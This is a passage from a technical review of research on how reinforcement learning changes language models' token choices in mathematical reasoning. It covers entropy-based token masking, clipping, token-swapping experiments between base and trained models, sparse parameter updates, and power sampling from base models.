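If the reversal explains the original results, weakening improbable tokens should help with 2 updates per batch and hurt with 16, and the high-entropy mask should do better with 16. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* tested all these combinations on mathematics, questions about tables (HiTab) and a number puzzle (Countdown). Each cell gives the score with 2 updates, then with 16.

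| Tokens used | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | HiTab, Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 38.7, 36.0 | 68.4, 65.8 | 73.3, 74.4 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 35.4, 35.0 | 64.3, 61.8 | 70.6, 73.8 |
| Bottom 80% by entropy | 35.6, 30.1 | 67.0, 65.1 | 61.8, 74.0 |
| All, with improbable ones weakened | 33.4, 26.5 | 68.9, 66.6 | 65.8, 57.4 |

The mathematics results move in the predicted directions. The mask trails DAPO by 3.3 points with 2 updates and by 1 point with 16, while weakening improbable tokens trails it by 5.3 points and then 9.5. On HiTab, weakening improbable tokens slightly beats DAPO at both settings, which the reversal doesn't predict. The comparison also puts Yang and colleagues' remedies at a disadvantage, because it combines the two and sets $\alpha$ to 0.3, while they recommend using one at a time and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 for mathematics.

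The low-entropy tokens did better here than in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. In mathematics with 2 updates, training on the bottom 80% improved the model as much as training on the top 20%, and on HiTab it improved the model more at both settings. The bottom 80% did much worse in mathematics with 16 updates and on Countdown with 2. The mathematics result fits the clipping account, since clipping tends to remove rare choices at confident positions, which are the low-entropy tokens with the largest gradients. The Countdown result doesn't fit, because the low-entropy tokens caught up there when the number of updates rose to 16.

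The paper's method keeps more of the improbable tokens. It divides tokens into five groups by probability and widens the clipping limits for groups whose ratios vary more. The mathematics average rose to 39.9 with 2 updates and 38.7 with 16. The standard limits were therefore probably discarding useful training signal when there were many updates. Much of the benefit may come from looser limits alone. On Countdown with 16 updates, a single loose upper limit for all tokens reached 75.9, close to the adaptive method's 76.3.

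*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the mask on larger models. With one update per batch, and therefore no clipping, the mask raised the five-benchmark average by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B, from 48.6% to 50.7%, but by only 0.1 for Qwen3-14B. With 8 updates per batch, it beat GRPO by more than 4 points on both models. However, GRPO with DAPO's looser upper clipping limit did just as well without the mask. Both methods scored 51.5% on the 32B model, and on the 14B model GRPO with the looser limit scored 56.2%, compared with 55.9% with the mask.

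*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that neither method had much effect on smaller models. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the entropy mask changed GRPO's average score by −0.5, −0.7 and +0.8 points. Yang and colleagues' method lowered it slightly at every size.

None of these studies closely repeats the original experiment. Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and the mask made answers longer. The later studies capped answers at between 3,072 and 8,192 tokens, which may have prevented the same benefit. The mask could well help large models that have room for long reasoning, but the evidence still comes mainly from the runs in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*.

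### What high entropy actually marks

The alternatives at a high-entropy token may mean the same thing, although the mask also assumes that these tokens are where the model decides how to proceed. If a model gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 40%, the entropy is 0.673 nats. That is just enough to put the position in the top fifth, even though the next step of the argument may be the same with either word.

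In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify decisions by their function. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. The groups that appeared in the most solutions became their list of planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". Every token in such a phrase counts as a planning token, and all other tokens count as execution.

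Most planning tokens had high entropy, defined here as the top 30%, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the rest only vary the wording or a calculation. Entropy can still help identify planning tokens. For example, if 3% of all tokens are planning tokens and 60% of those have high entropy, planning tokens make up 6% of the high-entropy group, twice their share of the text. The list is incomplete by design, so some planning tokens must have ended up in the execution group.

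To use the distinction in training, they increased each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. This reinforces planning tokens 20% more in correct rollouts and penalizes them 20% less in wrong ones. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did worse on two of the six. They didn't test the method against the high-entropy mask, so it isn't clear that planning tokens are the better target.

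Their training curves also suggest that execution tokens matter early in training. Several models first became much more confident in calculations and other routine steps, and their planning phrases became more varied only later. In some stronger models, the first phase was short or missing. If execution tokens do matter in that phase, dropping low-entropy tokens should hurt a weak model more than a strong one, which might be why the mask helped the 32B model most.

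Which tokens have high entropy can also depend on earlier training. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. With reinforcement learning alone, the forking tokens tended to be general connectors such as "but" and "because". When they first used SFT on human-written explanations, the forking tokens were more related to the task.

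### Rare words that change direction

Huang and colleagues argue that low probability is a better sign of exploration than high entropy. They examined the text Qwen3-14B-Base wrote at the start of GRPO training. The 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly routine items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. The 1% with the lowest probability included many words that change the direction of an argument, such as "but", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

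This looks inconsistent with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which found words like "wait" and "however" among the tokens with the highest entropy. But Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each common word in the output of a model that already reasoned at length, while Huang and colleagues took the most extreme individual tokens from a base model.

During ordinary GRPO training, the model gradually stopped writing the exploratory words where they had low probability. "Wait" came to appear mainly where the model was already likely to write it, as part of a fixed pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong rollouts, where every word receives the same penalty but the penalty affects an unusual word more because its gradient is large.

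Their remedy, Lp-Reg, protects a token's probability from being pushed towards zero if the token is among the least probable 0.5–1% in the batch, has a negative advantage, and is still at least 2% as probable as the most probable token at that position. Training collapsed without the last condition, which filters out words that don't belong in the text, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a proof.

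With one update per batch, Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on Qwen3-14B, against 57.5% for the high-entropy mask and 57.4% for GRPO. With 8 updates, it roughly matched the best alternatives on the 14B model and did slightly worse than them on Qwen2.5-32B. In a more direct comparison, Huang and colleagues applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead. Accuracy didn't improve, and the model's entropy rose briefly and then collapsed.

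This is good evidence that rare tokens are worth protecting, but not that they should drive the updates. It may also be closer to the advice of Yang and colleagues than it seems, because weakening the updates from improbable tokens also weakens the penalties they receive in wrong rollouts, and Lp-Reg works by countering those penalties.

### Combining entropy and probability

Lv and colleagues combine the two criteria in a Relative Surprisal Index (RSI), which compares how surprising a token is with how surprising tokens at that position are on average:

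$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\log p}{H}$$

$H$ is again the token entropy. An RSI of 0 means the token is exactly as surprising as the average for its position. Tokens that were easy to predict have values near 1, and very unlikely tokens have large negative values. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, both get an RSI of 0. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the likely token gets 0.82 and the unlikely one −81. Lv and colleagues train a 7B model only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and 0.8, which includes both tokens from the first example and excludes both from the second.

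Selecting tokens by RSI removes the large gradients that come from rare choices at confident positions without removing every improbable token. On Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the average score from 18.5% to 21.8%, while keeping only tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 lowered it to 16.2%. Without the lower limit on RSI, the gain disappeared, and without the upper limit, it was only 0.6 points.

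Across the three model sizes, selecting by RSI beat GRPO by 2.1 to 3.3 points, mostly on AMC problems. The gain on AIME was never more than 0.7 points. Lv and colleagues used a different upper limit for each size, in each case the best of the three they tried. The other two limits gave gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points. All the runs used one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

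## 2026: comparing base and trained models token by token

Masking or reweighting tokens changes the whole course of training, so it is hard to tell from those experiments what reinforcement learning normally does to a model. A more direct method is to give a base model and its trained version the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. *Sparse but Critical* did this in March 2026, mainly for Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO and SimpleRL versions on AIME problems.

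### Measuring the change at one position

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' distributions and $m$ is their average,

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The JS divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they have no token in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it has the same value whichever model comes first, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. If the base model gives two tokens 40% and 60%, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the JS divergence is 0.086.

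The trained model wrote the answers, and the Qwen team computed both models' distributions at each position. They sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 70%, and measured the divergence on these shortened distributions. This can distort the divergence at single positions. In the example, the trained model would keep only its 80% token, and the divergence would rise to 0.27. If a token rose from 72% to 99%, both models would keep only that token, and the divergence would be zero. But the overall pattern was similar when the team used estimates of the full distributions.

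This measure produced the earlier figures of more than 83% of positions nearly unchanged under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The shares were similarly high for Mistral-Small-24B, which is from another model family, and for a Qwen3-8B model that had trained for longer. Some of this is unsurprising, since more than half the tokens in a typical answer are nearly certain to begin with and leave little room for change. But SFT changed far more positions in the same base model. The SFT model learned from 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers, so part of the difference may come from imitating another model's style rather than from SFT itself.

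The divergence was highest on average at the start of an answer, lower in the middle, and slightly higher at the end, where the model formats its result. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that it was even more concentrated at the start when they trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics. The KL divergence between base and trained models peaked in the first two tokens and stayed small after that. Training raised Qwen3-14B's probability of opening with "Alright," from 4% to 58%. When the Olmo base model continued an opening written by the trained version, its accuracy matched the trained model's.

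### Swapping tokens between the models

The Qwen team's token-swapping test mixes the two models as follows:

1. At each position, both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If the JS divergence is below a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 for these tests, the base model chooses the next token.
3. If it is above the threshold, the trained model chooses instead.
4. The chosen token joins the text, and both models continue from there.

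After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes the answer alone. The reverse test swaps the two models' roles. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that had to change to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The tests used 32 answers per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens in base text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in trained text | Accuracy |
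|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.47%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.89%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

These counts leave out interventions where both models picked the same token. Including them raises the 38 to 75 and the 280 to 410. Accuracy changed gradually with more interventions, so no single token was decisive, although the first few already had a measurable effect. Using the trained model's tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly.

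The result partly follows from the rule, because the trained model chooses the token wherever the two models clearly differ, and they nearly agree everywhere else. Small differences across the hundreds or thousands of remaining positions in an answer could still have added up, but the experiment showed that they hardly affected accuracy. The rule has to run the trained model at every position to find the 38 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could improve a base model by editing only those tokens.

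Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule with no threshold in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Their hybrid uses the trained model's most probable token wherever it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model. GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The hybrid reached 18.4% with about 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

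Every hybrid answer began with "Alright". Forcing only that word on the base model raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the hybrid's total gain. The other inserted tokens added 5.2 points, so the opening mattered less here than in the Olmo experiment. In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's particular choices, not just from sampling less randomly.

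The inserted tokens also changed what the base model wrote next. Hybrid answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. A few replacements, such as "Wait" for "So", visibly led the base model to check its work. But in 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements that altered the text were ordinary changes of wording. The Qwen team also found that most swapped tokens looked plausible and were often interchangeable to a human reader. This makes it hard to tell from the words alone which replacements mattered.

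### Which tokens move up

*Sparse but Critical* compared the trained model's first choice with the base model's ranking at positions where the JS divergence between the two models was above 0.1. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same first choice and only its probability had changed. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. SFT more often raised tokens from outside the base model's top three.

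Reinforcement learning therefore mostly reorders a short list of tokens that the base model already considered plausible. The Qwen team warns that the rare exceptions may still matter, because DAPO produced more of them and also improved accuracy more.

SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain, but DAPO also changed predictions the base model had been confident in. The DAPO result qualifies the claim in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that training mainly adjusts high-entropy tokens.

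DAPO's looser upper clipping limit is one likely reason. In training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a limit of 0.28 led to more changes at confident positions than a limit of 0.2. The difference can compound over training. If a token's probability starts at 1% and rises to the limit in each of ten rounds, it reaches 11.8% with the looser limit and 6.2% with the tighter one.

In a small measurement reported in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found that the change was more concentrated. Qwen3-14B wrote the first 64 tokens of its answers to 32 mathematics prompts, always choosing the most probable token. Verma computed how much reinforcement learning had changed each token's log-probability, in either direction. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the top half accounted for 99.8%. The rank correlation between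 entropy and change was 0.95.

Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes almost only the tokens where the model was unsure. That conclusion is too broad for a test of 2,048 tokens from one pair of models, all taken from the openings of answers. The base model also wrote all the text, so the test did not cover the contexts that the trained model's own choices lead to, which *Sparse but Critical* examined.

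Zhang and colleagues found much the same as Verma on full-length answers, also written by the base model. They marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models and tested whether the base model's entropy alone could identify them. A marked position had higher entropy than an unmarked one about 95% of the time, so the base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where GRPO changes it, at least in text the base model wrote. But knowing where to intervene isn't enough to improve accuracy, since simple rules that inserted words such as "Wait" at likely positions lowered the base model's accuracy from 10% to below 5%.

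### The direction of a change

Divergence measures how much a distribution changed, but not which tokens gained. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, which the ICLR conference published as *Beyond Magnitude*, therefore used the signed change in a token's log-probability:

$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)$$

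A positive $\Delta \log p$ means training made the token $y_t$ more likely. They repeated the swapping test on AIME 2024 with three pairs of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. They drew each token from the base model and used a rule to decide whether to replace it with a fresh draw from the trained model. One rule replaced tokens where the base model's entropy was high, another where the KL divergence was high, and a third where $\Delta \log p$ was strongly negative. All three could match the trained model's accuracy. The $\Delta \log p$ rule needed the fewest replacements, about 10% of tokens, and the entropy rule needed the most.

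The $\Delta \log p$ rule has an advantage because it depends on which token the base model drew. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 50% each and training has moved them to 90% and 10%. A rule based on entropy or divergence gives the same result at this position whichever token was drawn, so it may replace the better one. The $\Delta \log p$ rule replaces the token, with a draw from the trained model, only when the base model drew the worse one, which is half the time. The better token then appears in 95% of answers, compared with 90% in the trained model's own output. The smaller number of replacements therefore reflects this advantage as well as any better ability to locate important positions.

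If the direction of change is useful, going further in that direction might help. Huang, Meng and colleagues tried this without further training, using

$$\pi_{\text{extra}} \propto \pi_{\text{RL}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

If there were only two possible tokens and training had raised one from 50% to 80%, the formula would raise it further to about 82% with $\gamma$ = 0.1, the value used for DAPO-32B. Applying the formula to 5.2% of tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5% to 55.3%, and applying it to 20% gave no further gain. The improvement is less than one of the 30 problems, and the method requires running both the base and trained models.

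They also found that the tokens with the largest increases had low probabilities in both models, and they attribute the sparse changes to the large gradients of improbable tokens. The link between low probability and large increases is partly arithmetic, because a token that starts at 90% can gain at most 0.105 in log-probability, while one that starts at 1% can gain up to 4.6. Better evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the least probable tokens in the rollouts. Even a mild filter, a top-p of 0.95, lowered accuracy substantially.

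Training experiments based on these findings don't clearly favor one kind of token. Huang, Meng and colleagues gave improbable tokens more weight, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for DAPO. In the same comparison, the method of Yang and colleagues, which gave them less weight, reached 43.1% but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. *Sparse but Critical* also tested two opposite weightings on this model. Giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities were changing quickly raised the average from 42.5% to 45.1%, and favoring those changing slowly raised it to 44.9%.

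### Few changed parameters

Changes to the parameters are also sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The parameters that did change were spread across nearly all layers. In two cases, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first run and did as well or better on the tests.

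Changing a small share of a network's parameters can still alter the network in many independent ways. Most of the parameters are stored in matrices, and the rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix. If training changes every entry on the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and nothing else, it changes only 0.1% of the entries, but the update has the full rank of 1,000. If it adds the same number to every entry, the update has a rank of 1. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the average rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum.

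An update's rank counts small and large directions equally. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore kept only the largest direction of each update and rescaled it to the original strength. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), models built this way reason almost as well as fully trained ones. An update can thus have nearly full rank even though one direction produces most of the improvement in reasoning.

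Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. The gradients are dense, but reinforcement learning takes such small steps that rounding removes most of the changes to the parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates that are nearly dense in a 32-bit format but leave about 99% of the parameters unchanged in the 16-bit copy used to generate rollouts.

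The contrast with SFT remains when the measurement accounts for the format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36–92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the set of changed parameters grows as training continues.

Verma rejects the idea of a subnetwork because no parameter in either of two trained models had changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's parameters. That threshold is much higher than the one Mukherjee and colleagues used. If the standard deviation were 0.02, Verma's threshold would be 0.0002, compared with their 0.00001. Verma's result therefore shows that all the changes were small, but not that they were spread evenly.

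Sparse parameter changes don't explain sparse token changes either, because every position shares the same parameters.

### From small choices to whole answers

The Qwen team conclude that reinforcement learning steers the model towards lines of reasoning that were "otherwise accessible under the base model". That doesn't follow from the token measurements, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If 40 choices each become twice as likely and the rest stay the same, the whole answer becomes $2^{40}$ (about $10^{12}$) times as likely. The team inserted about 40 tokens to reproduce SimpleRL's gain on AIME 2024.

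Each of these choices could look unremarkable. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 40% at each of the 40 positions and the trained model gives it 80%, as in the first example. The right token could be the base model's second choice every time, and the JS divergence between the full distributions would be only 0.086. Yet the base model would choose the right token at all 40 positions about once in $8 \times 10^{15}$ attempts, and the trained model would do so about once in 7,500.

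This calculation can also exaggerate what training has achieved, because it gives the probability of one exact text, and a solution can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If most of the 40 choices are between words like "so" and "therefore", the base model can almost never produce that text and still solve the problem often. The effect of training on the solve rate depends on how many of the choices affect whether the answer is correct. The table uses the same probabilities of 40% and 80% and assumes that one wrong choice makes the answer wrong.

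| Necessary choices | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Base model, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 33% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 1.2% | 0.0003% |
| 40 | almost 0 | 0.01% | almost 0 |

If a solution depends on five necessary choices, the base model would usually find it within 256 attempts, and training has made it reliable. With 20 such choices, the base model would need about 90 million attempts, so training has made available a solution that was practically out of reach. These two cases look the same at any single position, and the swapping tests don't distinguish them either, because each inserted token changes the text that the base model continues from. A base model that writes 96% of a correct answer with the help of inserted tokens might never have reached that answer alone.

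Repeated sampling is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found 19 AIME problems that their hybrid solved at least once in 16 attempts and the base model didn't, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve them. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the 120 problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

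The hybrid may have done better because it kept more variety. In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model began in an average of 3.2 different ways, compared with 9.7 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model. The trained model's token choices may therefore be more useful than you would expect from its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid found reasoning the base model lacked.

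## 2025 and 2026: getting the same gains without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only makes some of a model's existing answers more likely, a method that does the same with less training should work as well. Some researchers changed only how they sampled from the base model, with no training and no reward. Others kept the reward but trained briefly on answers the base model had already written.

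### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpened the base model in the narrower sense, without a reward for correctness. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises each complete answer's probability $p(y)$ to a power $\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

Karan and Du used an $\alpha$ of 4 for reasoning tasks, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

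Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but doing so one token at a time gives a different result. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 40% of the time and token B 60% of the time. A has only one possible ending and B has two equally likely ones, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The power distribution starts with A 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable answer. Low-temperature sampling starts with A only 16% of the time because it raises the 40% and 60% to the fourth power without accounting for the endings.

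Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The base model adds a block of 192 tokens to the answer, sampling at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The sampler replaces the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

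$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ as a rewrite of $x$. The second fraction corrects for the model being more likely to propose some texts than others. For answers averaging 679 tokens, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

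Karan and Du compared it with GRPO models that had trained on MATH questions. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
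| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Its lead over GRPO in programming is less impressive because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. The Phi results are a poor comparison because GRPO barely improved Phi at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 with power sampling.

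Later samplers aim to sample from the same power distribution with less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on high-entropy positions, because the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few of them.

Raising probabilities to the fourth power, like lowering the temperature, barely changes positions where the model is confident, but it turns 60% and 40% into 84% and 16%. Sharpening without any reward would therefore also produce sparse changes at uncertain positions, so finding such changes between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning doesn't show what the reward contributed.

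### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tried Karan and Du's sampler on the models they had used for token swapping. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three pairs of models, whereas the table above implies 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while Karan and Du measured them relative to ordinary sampling. If we use the low-temperature score as the baseline, the 87% falls to 61%.

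On AIME 2024 and 2025, the sampler did no better overall than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With Qwen3-8B it scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.0% for greedy decoding and 26.7% after GRPO. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Any method that favors probable text risks repetition, because once a model has repeated a line a few times, another repeat becomes very likely.

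### What the samplers are doing

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these samplers gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high $\alpha$, the Metropolis–Hastings version almost never accepts a rewrite unless it is more probable than the old text, so it mostly moves towards more probable answers. *Power-SMC* extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies those with the most weight. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set came from only six distinct beginnings.

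If the samplers mainly select probable text, a simpler selection rule should work as well. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 answers at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable partial answers and copied them. This scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Choosing among finished answers (best-of-N) by their average token probability scored 67.2%, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also found that best-of-N did worse than power sampling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, repeated selection scored slightly below low-temperature sampling, and *Power-SMC* scored only slightly above it.

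Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way scored 78.4% on MATH-500, higher than any of the samplers, but the base version of the same model collapsed to very short answers. The samplers avoided this collapse because they approximated the power distribution so poorly.

The power distribution favors short answers because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as one of 200. Ordinary sampling still produces long answers because there are so many of them. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to $2 \times 10^{18}$, and the larger number of long answers may no longer offset it.

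### Adding a reward for correct answers

Mittal and colleagues compared sharpening with a reward for correctness inside a single objective. They replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the power distribution, which gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the usual optimum for training with a KL penalty. As $\beta$ grows, the reward matters less and the result approaches the power distribution. Mittal and colleagues call the general case tilted sampling. They also trained models on each signal alone, without a penalty. A model trained only to maximize the original model's log-probability should end up giving that model's single most probable answer.

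Training started from models that already followed instructions. The 3B models trained for 500 steps on MATH questions, and the 4B model trained for 1,000 steps on a harder set. The best version in the table is the checkpoint that early stopping would have kept.

| Model and test | Before training | Power sampling, no training | Trained on log-probability: best, last | Trained on correctness: last |
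|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3% | 65.8% | 63.5%, 19.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2% | 46.3% | 40.9%, 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 27.6% | 35.4%, 12.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6% | 24.4% | 28.5%, 19.9% | 32.2% |

On MATH-500, sharpening at sampling time was sometimes competitive with training on correctness. With Qwen2.5-3B, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, scored 69.2%, better than training on correctness. On AIME, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found on other models.

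Training on log-probability collapsed because the objective favors bad answers. The optimization itself worked, since the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the answers grew shorter. When Mittal and colleagues computed the log-probability over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early no longer raised the reward, the last version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%. The bias towards short answers therefore explains most of the collapse, but removing it still left the model only 1.7 points above where it started.

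A strong enough reward for correctness also prevented the collapse. With $\alpha = 4$, the last version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8% without the reward and 65.6% with the reward at $\beta = 0.0001$. Mild sharpening was much less prone to collapse, even without the reward. With $\alpha = 1.25$, Qwen3-4B rose from 29.5% to 35.2% on AIME 2024 and held that level to the end of training. Adding the reward raised the score to 44.2%, but training with the same reward and no sharpening reached 45.3%.

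This is good evidence that a model's own probabilities can't replace a check on its answers, especially on hard problems. It doesn't show that the models learned new solutions from the reward, since rewarding correctness can itself be sharpening in the broad sense. Training capped the 4B model's answers at 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME, so some of its gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

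### Where the trained model's first choice differs

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) still checked whether answers were correct, but asked whether the rest of reinforcement learning was necessary. They first compared four pairs of base and trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In each pair, they had the base model answer MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding and recorded which token the trained model would have chosen at every position.

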